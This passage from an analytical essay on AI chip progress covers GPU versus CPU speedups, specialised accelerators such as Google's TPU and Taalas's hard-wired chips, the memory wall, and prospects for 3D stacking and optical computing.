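Other researchers reported similar speedups with vaguer baselines. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) found that GPUs trained large networks more than 40 times as fast as "standard microprocessors", and *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported a speedup of more than 50 times. *Massively Deep Artificial Neural Networks for Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2015) reported a speedup of more than 20 times over multi-core processors.

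A team at Intel thought such comparisons were unfair to CPUs. Their paper, *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010), compared a quad-core Intel CPU with the GTX 280, the GPU that Raina and colleagues had used, and ran tuned code on both. Over 14 kinds of calculation, the GPU was on average only 2.5 times as fast. It was slower at sorting and about 15 times as fast at detecting collisions between objects, where it could use circuits made for graphics. At multiplying matrices, the main work of a neural network, it was 3.9 times as fast, but it had twice as many transistors, so per transistor it was only about twice as fast at this task.

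Intel sells CPUs, and Nvidia pointed out that the GTX 280 was a generation old and said it believed Intel had run the GPU code without optimising it, in a reply quoted in DV Hardware's *Intel: GPUs are only up to 14 times faster than CPUs*. The second complaint looks weak, since Lee and colleagues describe tuning most of the programs for each chip and using the best available GPU code for several others, including matrix multiplication. They also left out the time needed to move data to the GPU, an omission that favours the GPU.

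Nvidia's better argument, reported in HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance*, was that getting the most out of a multi-core CPU takes an expert. A researcher without that expertise might really have seen a 40-fold speedup. But part of it would have come from replacing poor CPU code, which could have been improved without new hardware. For a network that mostly multiplies matrices, the gain from the chip itself was probably closer to fourfold in 2010.

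### How much the slowdown caused

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) calls the use of GPUs for neural networks a "hardware fluke", because sales of video game hardware had already paid for the design. AI researchers therefore did not need to reach a break-even volume themselves. Engineers had built specialised chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market, each new version cost too much. *Arch2030* (Ceze, Hill and Wenisch, 2016) similarly found that specialised designs had succeeded commercially only in enormous markets such as games and mobile video.

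By Thompson and Spanuth's formula, a specialised chip that costs the same as a CPU and stays in use for four years must be 2.4 times as fast to be worth choosing if CPUs improve by 48 per cent a year, and 1.2 times as fast if they improve by 8 per cent. The GTX 280's lead at matrix multiplication with tuned code exceeds both thresholds. So if prices were similar, researchers had good reason to switch even without a slowdown, and Thompson and Spanuth think that deep learning users would probably have specialised anyway.

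The slowdown mattered more because CPUs then fell so far short of their earlier growth. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs, won a well-known image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, against 25.8 per cent for the previous year's best program. If CPU performance per dollar had kept growing by 48 per cent a year, it would by then have been 23 times its 2004 level, but at the measured rates it was only about four times that level. This sixfold shortfall is larger than the tuned GPU's whole lead in 2010. If CPUs had kept improving at the earlier rate, researchers might have trained similar networks without GPUs only a few years later.

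Researchers could also have bought more CPUs. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* calls this "scaling out", as opposed to "scaling up" with GPUs. This was a real alternative, but few research groups had 1,000 machines.

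Supercomputers give somewhat better evidence that the slowdown itself pushed buyers towards specialised chips. Their users had long run calculations that suited specialised hardware, but had given up on it while CPUs were improving quickly. Until 2010 only a handful of the 500 fastest supercomputers used specialised processors. In 2018, for the first time, the new machines on the list got more of their performance from specialised processors than from CPUs. Better programming tools, such as Nvidia's CUDA, arrived during the same period and explain some of the shift.

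### If GPUs slow down too

In AI, the GPU is now the general-purpose chip that a more specialised one has to beat. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, almost the same as the CPU's rate in 2000–2004. At that pace, GPUs make up a twofold difference in about 1.7 years. Hooker says a new chip takes two to three years to develop, so a design with twice the performance per dollar of today's GPUs could be behind by the time it goes on sale.

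This overstates the difficulty somewhat, because part of the GPU's progress comes from better manufacturing, which a specialised chip can use too. The journal version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* assumes that all chips have access to the latest process. Even so, if GPUs stopped improving, a twofold lead would last as long as people needed the same calculations, and some designs that are not worth developing now would become profitable.

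The resulting gain would probably be modest, though. AI chips sell in such large numbers that design costs are already a small obstacle. A hypothetical design cost of $1 billion, spread over a million chips, adds $1,000 to the cost of a chip that may sell for $30,000. So companies can already afford to develop specialised designs with a large advantage over GPUs, and a slowdown would mainly make designs with a small advantage worth developing too. These would arrive at least two or three years after GPU progress stopped, and later if companies were slow to recognise this.

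### Fast-lane and slow-lane tasks

Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a fast lane of tasks that get specialised chips and a slow lane of tasks that stay on CPUs. Some tasks stay on CPUs because specialisation doesn't speed them up much. A bank's database, for example, can't safely process all its transactions in parallel. If an account holds $125 and two requests to withdraw $100 arrive together, a chip that checked both at once would approve both.

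Other tasks have too few users to justify a specialised chip. Climate modellers could in theory get more precise results from specialised hardware, but they are a small community and mostly use standard chips. Thousands of small users might together need enough chips to justify a design but be unable to organise a joint order. Cloud companies can partly solve this problem by buying or designing the chips and renting them out.

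The cost of rewriting software also discourages users from switching to specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth estimate this cost at $11 per line, so rewriting a program of 100,000 lines for a new chip would cost about $1 million, and rewriting the 45 million lines of Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million. Once users have switched, the same cost discourages them from returning to general-purpose chips. This could delay a successor to silicon, since companies have less reason to develop a new general-purpose technology if customers would have to rewrite their programs to use it.

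The shift to specialised chips could slow progress for their users as well as for those who stay with CPUs. Buyers of CPUs used to share the cost of improving them. When the buyers with the most suitable tasks leave, less money remains for better CPUs, so progress slows further and more buyers leave. Fabs make this worse, because building one and developing its process cost about 13 per cent more each year, while the chip market grew by 5 per cent. The number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2014–2016. If those trends continued, Thompson and Spanuth calculated, the market would support only one such company by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They gave this as a reason to expect new processes to arrive more slowly.

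TSMC, Intel and Samsung still make advanced chips in 2026, although new processes now arrive more slowly. The argument that specialised chips reduce shared demand is stronger for CPU design than for manufacturing. A company that switches from CPUs to AI accelerators stops paying for better CPUs, but its new chips may come from the same fabs. As Bajarin argues, demand for AI chips now pays for much of the progress in manufacturing, so it has made up for the shared demand lost there. If AI companies cut their spending, tasks that still run on CPUs would suffer too.

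### Which ideas the hardware favours

Hooker uses "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were poor at multiplying large matrices, and many of the specialised AI machines of that period were built for programs that followed logical rules, then the more popular approach.

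Neural networks now have the advantage. Hooker's example of a design now at a disadvantage is the capsule network, which was meant to improve image recognition when objects are rotated. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on hardware made for them, and Hooker acknowledges that such claims are hard to test.

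If Hooker is right, the speedups from AI chips partly reflect researchers' choice of methods that suit those chips. A chip that multiplies matrices 30 times faster makes a method 30 times faster only if the method consists of matrix multiplication. A new method that has to run on CPUs would have to use a thirtieth of the arithmetic to match that speed. Chip designers are unlikely to help it early on, because a specialised chip is viable only if its use lasts more than about three years, so they design for established methods.

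## How much specialised AI chips gain

According to Ceze and colleagues, specialised hardware can do an operation with as little as a ten-thousandth of the energy that software on a general-purpose CPU needs. Buyers of AI chips have much less to gain, because they already use GPUs, which contain many of the circuits that make specialised chips efficient.

### Where the gain comes from

A processor has to fetch each instruction, decode it and bring in the numbers it works on. In the talk *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2024), puts the energy for these steps at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an old 45 nm process. The arithmetic itself can take far less. The table shows how the split of energy between these steps and the arithmetic changes when one instruction does more work.

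| Instruction | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead (picojoules) | Overhead's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition, 16-bit | 1.5 | 30 | 95% |
| Four multiplications and additions, 16-bit | 6 | 30 | 83% |
| Multiplying small matrices, 16-bit | 110 | 30 | 21% |
| Multiplying small matrices, 8-bit | 160 | 30 | 16% |

GPUs already have the matrix instructions in the last two rows. By these figures, a chip with no instruction overhead would do only 1.2 to 1.3 times as much matrix arithmetic per joule as a GPU.

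Moving data also takes energy. Reading a number from memory outside the chip takes about 100 times as much energy as reading it from a small memory on the chip, according to *Domain-Specific Hardware* (2020), a reader's notes on a paper about chip design. Designers therefore try to use each number many times once it reaches the chip. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google's first TPU does this. Its grid of 256 by 256 multipliers holds the network's weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training. Inputs enter on the left and pass from one multiplier to the next, so the chip reads each input once and uses it 256 times.

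Shorter number formats save energy and space in the multipliers. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the bits in each number cuts the multiplier to roughly a quarter of its size. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and area needed for 16-bit numbers with a fractional part, and that adding them can take a 13th of the energy and a 38th of the area. Shorter numbers also need less memory and take less time to move.

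Finally, a chip can skip multiplications by zero. Recent Nvidia GPUs double their peak speed if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Trained networks don't normally have this pattern, so developers have to remove weights and check that the model still works well.

### Google's first TPU

Google started work on the TPU in 2013, when it calculated that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. It aimed for ten times the performance per dollar of GPUs at inference (running a trained network). Engineers designed the chip and had it working in data centres within 15 months.

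Jouppi and colleagues compared Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) with an Intel server CPU and one of the two processors on an Nvidia K80 card, both of which Google used at the time. They ran six of Google's own programs, two for each of three kinds of neural network.

| Kind of network | Share of TPU use | TPU speed relative to the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Simple layered networks | 61% | 17× and 60× |
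| Networks for sequences, such as speech and text | 29% | 8× and 1× |
| Convolutional networks, mostly for images | 5% | 25× and 26× |

The geometric mean gain is 13-fold, and the mean weighted by how much Google used each kind of program is 15-fold. Whole TPU servers did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as GPU servers. Google didn't publish prices, so Jouppi and colleagues used watts as a stand-in for cost, and nobody outside Google can tell whether the chip reached its target.

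Several things besides specialisation made the lead so large. The TPU used 8-bit integers, while the K80 had no fast 8-bit arithmetic. Google's users also needed quick answers. On one program with a response-time limit of 7 milliseconds, the K80 reached only 37 per cent of its highest throughput, while the TPU reached 80 per cent. Google also turned off a mode that raises the K80's clock speed, because the extra heat would have meant fewer cards per server.

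The result of 1× shows that slow memory limited the TPU. Four of the six programs spent much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, and on average the chip did 21 trillion operations per second out of a possible 92 trillion. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's faster type of memory would have made the TPU two to three times as fast.

GPUs have since adopted matrix units and short number formats. In NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Dally says that complex instructions make GPUs "as efficient as dedicated accelerators" while keeping them programmable. Epoch AI's prices roughly support this. Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 lead in performance per dollar, but they would lose that lead if the two companies charged 2.5 times what the chips cost them. This comparison uses peak speed, while the TPU study used real programs, but little of the 13-fold lead seems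 to remain.

### How GPUs became 5,000 times as fast

Nvidia's K20X, released in 2012, did 3.94 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Its B200, from 2024, does 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Dally splits this 5,000-fold gain into factors. Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) gives an earlier version of this breakdown that ends with the H100. The table's last column shows each factor's share of the growth to 2024 on a logarithmic scale.

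| Source of the gain | Factor, K20X to H100 | Factor, K20X to B200 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 | 41% |
| Matrix and other complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 30% |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 | 13% |
| Skipped zeros | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| More silicon per chip | 1 | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | |

These are gains in peak speed per chip, not in performance per dollar, since a B200 costs far more than a K20X did and contains two of the largest pieces of silicon that a fab can print. Dally puts the gain per watt at 1,250-fold, which implies that the newer chip uses about four times as much power. The gain in speed is about 630-fold when measured by Total Processing Performance, which corrects for the number of bits.

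By this account, better manufacturing contributed only a factor of three. Dally took the same view in a lecture summarised in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). However, the new instructions needed extra circuits, and better manufacturing supplied most of the transistors for them. The small factor is therefore not enough reason to expect designers to keep making large gains after transistors stop improving.

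### Separating design from transistors

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, developed a way to separate the two. They used the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how fast a chip should be, given its manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power. They then divided the measured improvement by the improvement that the model predicts:

return to specialisation = gain in performance ÷ gain expected from the transistors

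If a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one and its transistors account for a factor of five, better design accounts for the remaining factor of two.

Bitcoin mining is the purest case of specialisation, because miners repeat one fixed calculation, SHA-256, and earn more the faster and more cheaply they do it. They moved from CPUs to GPUs, then to reprogrammable chips called FPGAs, and finally to chips that can do only this calculation. The best of these chips did about 600,000 times as many calculations per second per square millimetre of chip as the CPU that Fuchs and Wentzlaff used as a baseline.

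Even the slowest mining chip was about 1,000 times as fast per square millimetre as the CPU, and the fastest was about 600 times as fast as the slowest. Better transistors made the later chips about 300 times as fast, and better design doubled that. One well-known design trick, which shares work between two loops of the calculation, gave a one-time gain of 20 per cent. Once designers had built a chip for the calculation, they had little left to improve. The data end by 2018, so they don't show whether later designers found more.

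Fuchs and Wentzlaff found similar patterns in older fields. The fastest video decoding chip was 64 times as fast as the slowest, but its design made slightly worse use of its transistors. Frame rates in games rose 13- to 16-fold across several generations of GPUs, but better design accounts for at most a 1.6-fold gain. Neural networks on FPGAs were the exception, with design gains of as much as sixfold within a few years, partly because researchers found ways to do the same calculation with fewer multiplications.

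They then projected how much further each field could go with 5 nm transistors, which they took to be the last generation. They assumed diminishing returns to better transistors for the low end of each range and proportional returns for the high end.

| Field | Gain in speed so far | Further gain in speed | Further gain in work per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding chips | 64× | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
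| Graphics on GPUs | 16× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Neural networks on FPGAs | 22.5× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |
| Bitcoin mining chips | 600× | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |

Because these projections include the move to 5 nm, the gains from design alone would be smaller. The range for video decoding is too wide to be very useful, and the neural network data cover only four years. Projections from past chips also can't account for a new approach, such as a shorter number format. The study supports the claim that a chip for a fixed calculation gets most of its design gain at the start, which is a weaker claim than its title suggests.

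A rough version of the same method suggests that Nvidia's 1,000-fold gain came almost entirely from more transistors, faster clocks, shorter number formats and skipped zeros. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and ran at 0.73 GHz, while the H100 has 80 billion and runs at 1.83 GHz. More transistors and faster clocks therefore account for a factor of about 28 (11.3 × 2.5). Dividing 1,000 by 28 leaves a factor of 36. Shorter formats and skipped zeros account for a factor of 32, so everything else in the design contributed a factor of about 1.1.

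The chip would have overheated if the extra transistors had worked as inefficiently as the old ones, and matrix instructions are a large part of the reason it doesn't. But the 12.5-fold gain from complex instructions depended on having 11 times as many transistors. The same instructions would have brought much less speed on a fixed manufacturing process.

The last three chip generations show the same thing more directly. The table gives peak 8-bit speeds when the chips skip zeros. The A100 speed comes from slides for an ACM talk, the H100 speed from a talk by Dally at a US government summit, and the B200 speed from Dally's 2024 talk.

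| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | Billion transistors | Speed per billion transistors | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1,248 | 54 | 23 | 2 |
| H100 | 4,000 | 80 | 50 | 3 |
| B200 | 10,000 | 208 | 48 | 8 |

Arithmetic per transistor roughly doubled from the A100 to the H100, partly because of a faster clock. It did not increase from the H100 to the B200 at 8-bit precision. The B200's fivefold gain over the H100 in Dally's chart comes from having 2.6 times as many transistors and switching to 4-bit numbers.

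### After four bits

Shorter number formats were the largest factor in Dally's account, and their gain is also the hardest to repeat. Going from 32 bits to 8 brought a 16-fold gain, or fourfold for each halving, but going from 8 to 4 brought only a twofold gain. Designers could halve the bits twice more, to a single bit, which would bring a further fourfold gain if each halving doubled the speed again.

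Models may not work well with very short number formats. With 4 bits, a number can take only 16 values, and with 2 bits only four. The chip startup Taalas used a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights in its first product and admits that the quality of the answers suffered. Very short formats are even harder to use for training, which involves many tiny adjustments to the weights. A further doubling seems possible for inference, but I wouldn't count on more.

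The same applies to skipping zeros. Nvidia's twofold gain requires half of the weights to be zero, and doubling it again would require three-quarters of them to be zero.

Dally nevertheless expects hardware to become another ten times as efficient by skipping zeros and improving number formats and data movement. His talk gives no date or breakdown, but it describes a 5 nm test chip that shows what might be possible. The chip does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when half of its inputs are zero, compared with about 11 trillion for Nvidia's B300.

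The test chip reaches that ninefold lead at 0.46 volts, where it presumably runs at its lowest clock speed, 152 MHz. At that speed it performs about 2 trillion operations per second per square millimetre, roughly a fifth of the B300's rate. Like other low-voltage chips, it gains energy efficiency but loses performance per dollar.

### What faster arithmetic leaves unchanged

An AI program also does work that matrix units don't speed up, such as looking up stored values or adding two long lists of numbers. These units therefore have a limited effect on the program's total running time. *Defying Moore*, an article on chip design, measured how much of their running time six programs spent on each kind of work on an A100.

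Arithmetic takes 73 per cent of the running time of BERT, a language model. Suppose a new chip does arithmetic ten times as fast and everything else at the old speed. A run that took 100 seconds would then take 34.3 seconds, with 7.3 for the arithmetic and 27 for the rest, so the new chip would run BERT 2.9 times as fast.

| Program | Time spent on arithmetic | Speedup with tenfold faster arithmetic | Speedup with infinitely fast arithmetic |
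|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (language) | 73% | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 43% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| DLRM (recommendations) | 14% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The new chip spends much of the remaining time waiting for memory. If it also had twice the memory bandwidth, BERT would run 3.9 times as fast instead of 2.9. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing speed doubled every 2.3 years while memory improved more slowly, a gap engineers call the memory wall.

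The memory wall matters most when a language model generates text. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and typically uses all its weights for each one. A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights takes up 8 gigabytes. A B200 reads 8 terabytes per second from memory, so it can produce at most 1,000 tokens per second for a single user. That takes about 16 trillion operations per second, well under 1 per cent of the chip's peak.

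To use the rest of its computing capacity, the chip has to serve many users together, reading each weight once and applying it to all their requests. This lowers the cost per token but makes each user wait longer. A design that removes the memory bottleneck therefore speeds up responses for a single user very substantially but increases total output much less.

### Chips without high-bandwidth memory

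GPUs keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Cerebras and Groq instead keep them in fast memory on the processor chip. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, Cerebras produces about 2,000 tokens per second for one user and Groq about 600, according to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*. On-chip memory takes far more silicon per bit, so a large model needs many such chips.

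The big chipmakers now combine both kinds of chip. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in a deal reported at $20 billion and presented its own Groq 3 chip in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). AMD (2026) announced a system in which its GPUs process the prompt and Cerebras chips generate the answer.

Taalas goes further and builds the weights into the chip. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) quotes the company's founder, Ljubisa Bajic, as saying that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it. The chip never has to fetch a weight. The first version, HC1, holds all of Llama 3.1 8B on 815 square millimetres of silicon, made on TSMC's 6 nm process. A server with ten HC1 cards uses 2.5 kilowatts.

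Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* reports that Taalas's HC1 chip produces 17,000 tokens per second for one user, costs a twentieth as much to build as the alternative and uses a tenth of the power. Taalas says the chip is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200. The company ran these tests itself, though anyone can try the chip through a public demonstration.

The 73-fold lead applies to serving a single user, which is when a GPU does worst. If a B200 served many users at once and reached only 10 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed, it would produce about 31,000 tokens per second in total. HC1 could still be cheaper per token, since it needs no expensive memory or liquid cooling, but the gain in output per dollar must be far below 73-fold. Bajic's twentyfold figure for cost is more relevant, but it needs independent testing.

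The chip can run only the model built into it, though users can change how much text the model takes in at once and make small adjustments to its behaviour. To make a chip for a new model, Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers, and says it can go from a finished model to working cards in two months.

The old chips then lose most of their value. Suppose a hard-wired chip costs a twentieth as much as a GPU with the same output, but its model stays in use for one year while the GPU lasts five. The company has to buy five hard-wired chips over that time, so the saving falls from twentyfold to fourfold. Llama 3.1 8B was already far from the best model of its size when HC1 appeared, and Bajic concedes that the model isn't at the leading edge.

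Companies also gain less and less from each further step in efficiency. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021) calculates what a company saves by moving a fixed amount of work to a chip that is S times as cost-efficient:

saving = old cost × (S − 1) ÷ S

For the same amount of work, a twofold improvement in performance per dollar cuts the cost by half, a fourfold improvement by three-quarters, and a twentyfold improvement by 95 per cent. A company with a steady workload may therefore prefer a fourfold gain on a flexible chip to a twentyfold gain on one that can run only a single model. A company that would use cheaper computing to do much more work has a stronger reason to choose the hard-wired chip.

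Model size is another constraint. Taalas's next design, HC2, should hold about 20 billion weights per chip, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 50 chips. AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for up to $2.9 billion, according to the Russian news report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its GPUs but has not said when it will sell products that use the technology.

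Hard-wired chips also can't train a model, because training changes the weights at every step. They could make AI much cheaper to use, but they wouldn't lower the cost of the training compute that forecasters such as Cotra try to predict.

### The case for more room

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues are more optimistic about the gains that remain after transistors stop shrinking. Their main example is a program that multiplies two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each. The simplest Python version took about seven hours. They rewrote it in a faster language, divided the work among 18 processor cores, arranged the data to suit the memory and used the processor's special instructions. The final version took less than half a second on the same machine, more than 60,000 times faster.

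This shows how much speed ordinary software wastes, but AI developers have already made most of these improvements. They use matrix libraries that experts have tuned for years. By Asterisk's estimate, training runs reach 30 to 75 per cent of a chip's peak speed, so perfect software would make them 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast. Leiserson and colleagues also recommend replacing complex processor cores with simpler ones and designing chips for particular fields. AI accelerators are largely built this way.

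*Defying Moore* offers better evidence about AI chips. It describes a design called Galileo, made of many small processors that send data directly to each other instead of repeatedly fetching it from shared memory. In simulations, a version designed for an older 12 nm process ran a standard set of AI programs 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's 7 nm A100 at inference and 2.2 times as fast at training. The two chips have about the same peak speed, so Galileo's gain came from keeping its arithmetic units in use more of the time.

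A larger version, still at 12 nm, was 1.4 times as fast as the 5 nm H100 at inference and 1.1 times as fast at training. In the article's model of manufacturing, moving a design from 12 nm to 5 nm makes it 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast. By that estimate, a 5 nm version would be 2.5 to 3.6 times as fast as the H100 at inference and 2.0 to 2.9 times as fast at training.

These numbers are probably too high, because nobody has built the chip and simulations tend to leave out problems that appear in a finished product. The larger version has 32 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for many current models, while the H100 has 80. It also performed worse than the H100 at training BERT, where Nvidia's chip switches to 8-bit numbers automatically. Still, much of the H100's arithmetic capacity sat idle, and the simulations suggest that a different arrangement of memory and processors could put some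 of it to use.

Redesigning individual circuits seems to bring less. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had cut the circuit area of Jalapeño, its own inference chip, by about 13 per cent in one main unit and 10 per cent in another. The models also improved parts of AMD's next flagship GPU by up to 14 per cent on a combined measure of power, speed and area. OpenAI says this was about a year's progress in less than five months. AI may bring the remaining gains sooner, but the circuits seem to have been good already, since the improvements were only 10 to 14 per cent. Jalapeño is only now reaching its first data centres, with a wider release planned for 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*.

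Better design could plausibly bring a 1.5- to fourfold gain on a fixed manufacturing process for a chip that can still train and run many different models. The low end combines circuit improvements like OpenAI's with a modest reduction in time spent waiting for data. The high end is slightly above Galileo's best simulated result. Moving to 2-bit numbers could double either figure for inference, if models stay accurate enough at that precision.

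Cotra's factor of six included a gain from moving to 8 bits, but chips have already made that move and gone on to 4 bits. Only the threefold gain she expected from more localised memory is still comparable, and it lies within the range of 1.5 to 4. Replacing her six with that range would lower her overall estimate from 144-fold to between 36- and 96-fold.

A tenfold gain from chip design alone looks realistic only for running a model that stays in use for years. If Taalas's twentyfold cost advantage is real and a model stays in use half as long as a GPU would, a dollar spent on hard-wired chips buys ten times as much output as a dollar spent on GPUs. This gain could come within a few years of a decision to build the chips, since putting each new model into silicon takes only two months.

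## New kinds of hardware

Hard-wired chips reach a tenfold gain by giving up flexibility. Hardware that can still train and run any model would probably need a new way to store, move or multiply numbers to gain as much. Engineers are working on several, and some report improvements of 100-fold or more. Most of these figures are for the energy efficiency of a single operation, not the performance per dollar of a whole computer.

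### Stacking memory on logic

An ordinary processor has one layer of transistors, and most of a model's weights sit in separate memory chips beside it. A stacked design puts memory above the arithmetic circuits and connects the two with many short vertical wires, so more data can move at once and each bit takes less energy to move. Monolithic stacking, in which a fab builds each layer on top of the last instead of joining finished chips, gives the densest connections. However, making ordinary silicon transistors takes enough heat to damage the layers below.

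A team from four US universities got round this by making the upper transistors from carbon nanotubes, at no more than 415 °C. SkyWater, a commercial manufacturer, made the chip. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025), it reads four times as much data per second and does four times as much computing as a flat chip of the same area. The team used old 90 and 130 nm processes, so the result shows the benefit of stacking, but the prototype doesn't rival a GPU.

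Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (2025) reports that, in simulations, future versions with more layers improved performance on AI programs up to 12-fold. The team also sees a path to a 100- to 1,000-fold improvement in energy-delay product, which is the energy a task takes multiplied by the time it takes. If speed and energy efficiency improved equally, a 100-fold improvement in this product would mean only a 10-fold gain in each, and a 1,000-fold improvement would mean about a 32-fold gain in each.

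Stacks are also hard to cool. The Belgian research centre imec studied a GPU with high-bandwidth memory on top of it instead of beside it. Halving the GPU's clock speed lowered the peak temperature from 120 °C to below 100 °C and slowed AI training by 28 per cent, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM on GPU architectures*. Imec says the slower stack still does more work per unit of package area than the side-by-side design, though that doesn't mean it does more work per dollar.

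Stacking shortens wires but does not by itself make each transistor cheaper. If a fab has to pattern every layer separately, each one adds cost and another chance of a defect. In a simple model:

cost per working transistor ∝ (B + n × L) ÷ (n × yⁿ)

Here B is the shared cost of the wafer and package, L is the cost of processing one layer, n is the number of layers, and y is the share of chips that survive the processing of each layer. If B and L are equal and y is 95 per cent, four layers cut the cost per transistor by 27 per cent compared with one layer, but 16 layers raise it by 15 per cent.

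Stacking layers of memory lowers the cost per bit much more when a fab can process many layers at once. Stacking 16 layers makes flash memory about ten times cheaper per bit, according to figures from the manufacturer Kioxia in Tom's Hardware's *Kioxia Says 3D XPoint 'Isn't the Future'*, because makers deposit and etch many flash layers together, as SemiWiki explains. For memory that a fab must build layer by layer, Kioxia expected the cost per bit to fall to 60 per cent of the single-layer cost at four or five layers and then rise, as De Maesschalck reports in *Kioxia sees no value in 3D stacked memory like 3D XPoint*. Kioxia sells flash and was criticising a rival technology, but its reasoning seems sound. Logic resembles memory built layer by layer, because its circuits are too irregular to etch through many layers at once.

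Stacking can still save money in other ways. In imec's model of a 5 nm chip, putting the circuits that don't shrink on an upper layer made with an older process cut the chip's cost by 33 per cent.

Buyers of AI chips could also gain from stacking even if transistors became more expensive, since silicon accounts for only about $700 of the price of a $26,000 accelerator. If stacking quadrupled that cost and doubled the chip's speed, the price would rise to $28,100 and performance per dollar would rise 1.85-fold. However, much of the extra speed would come from less waiting for memory, and the 1.5- to fourfold range for better chip design already includes some of that gain.

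### Computing with light

In an optical processor, the brightness of a beam can represent a number. A component that lets through 30 per cent of the light multiplies the number by 0.3, and a detector that receives several beams adds them up. Beams of different colours can share a channel without disturbing each other, so the same components can do several calculations at once. The multiplication itself takes very little energy.

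A photonic chip has to convert digital numbers into light and the results back into digital numbers. Multiplying N inputs by a table of N × N weights takes N² multiplications but only about 2N conversions. With eight inputs, that is one conversion for every four multiplications, and with 128 inputs, one for every 64. Larger tables therefore need fewer conversions per multiplication, but they also divide the light among more paths. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, calculate that in one common design only 1/N² of an input's light reaches each output. For 100 inputs that is a ten-thousandth, so the lasers need much more power.

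Precision is expensive too. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, model the power of a converter as:

converter power = constant × 2^(bits) × conversions per second

Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore takes 16 times the power, whereas a digital multiplier becomes only about four times as large.

The most complete optical processor so far comes from the company Lightmatter, whose *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) describes a package of six chips with a million optical components and 50 billion transistors. The processor runs standard programs for recognising images, processing language and playing Atari games, with accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital hardware. It does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and uses about 80 watts, including the light.

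Lightmatter's optical processor performs 0.8 trillion operations per joule, less than half of the 1.8 trillion that Nvidia's B300 performs. The B300 is also 38 times as fast and does roughly 30 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per square millimetre. Lightmatter made optical arithmetic accurate enough for unmodified AI models, but did not make it cheaper. The company now concentrates on using light to connect chips.

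Optical processors could improve a good deal. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate upper limits of 10 to 15 trillion operations per joule for the two most efficient of three designs, at an accuracy comparable to a digital chip with 4-bit weights. The B300 already does about 11 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. The optical estimate covers the optical circuits and converters, while the B300's power rating also covers its memory, so the comparison favours the optical designs.

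Zhu and colleagues are more optimistic. They simulated three designs together with converters, lasers and memory, and one was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200. That design comes from Zhu's earlier work, and nobody seems to have built it at full scale. Another design can't run the attention step of modern language models, because both sets of numbers in that step change constantly. A CPU takes about 1.5 milliseconds to prepare such a chip for a new 12 × 12 table of numbers, far longer than light takes to pass through it.

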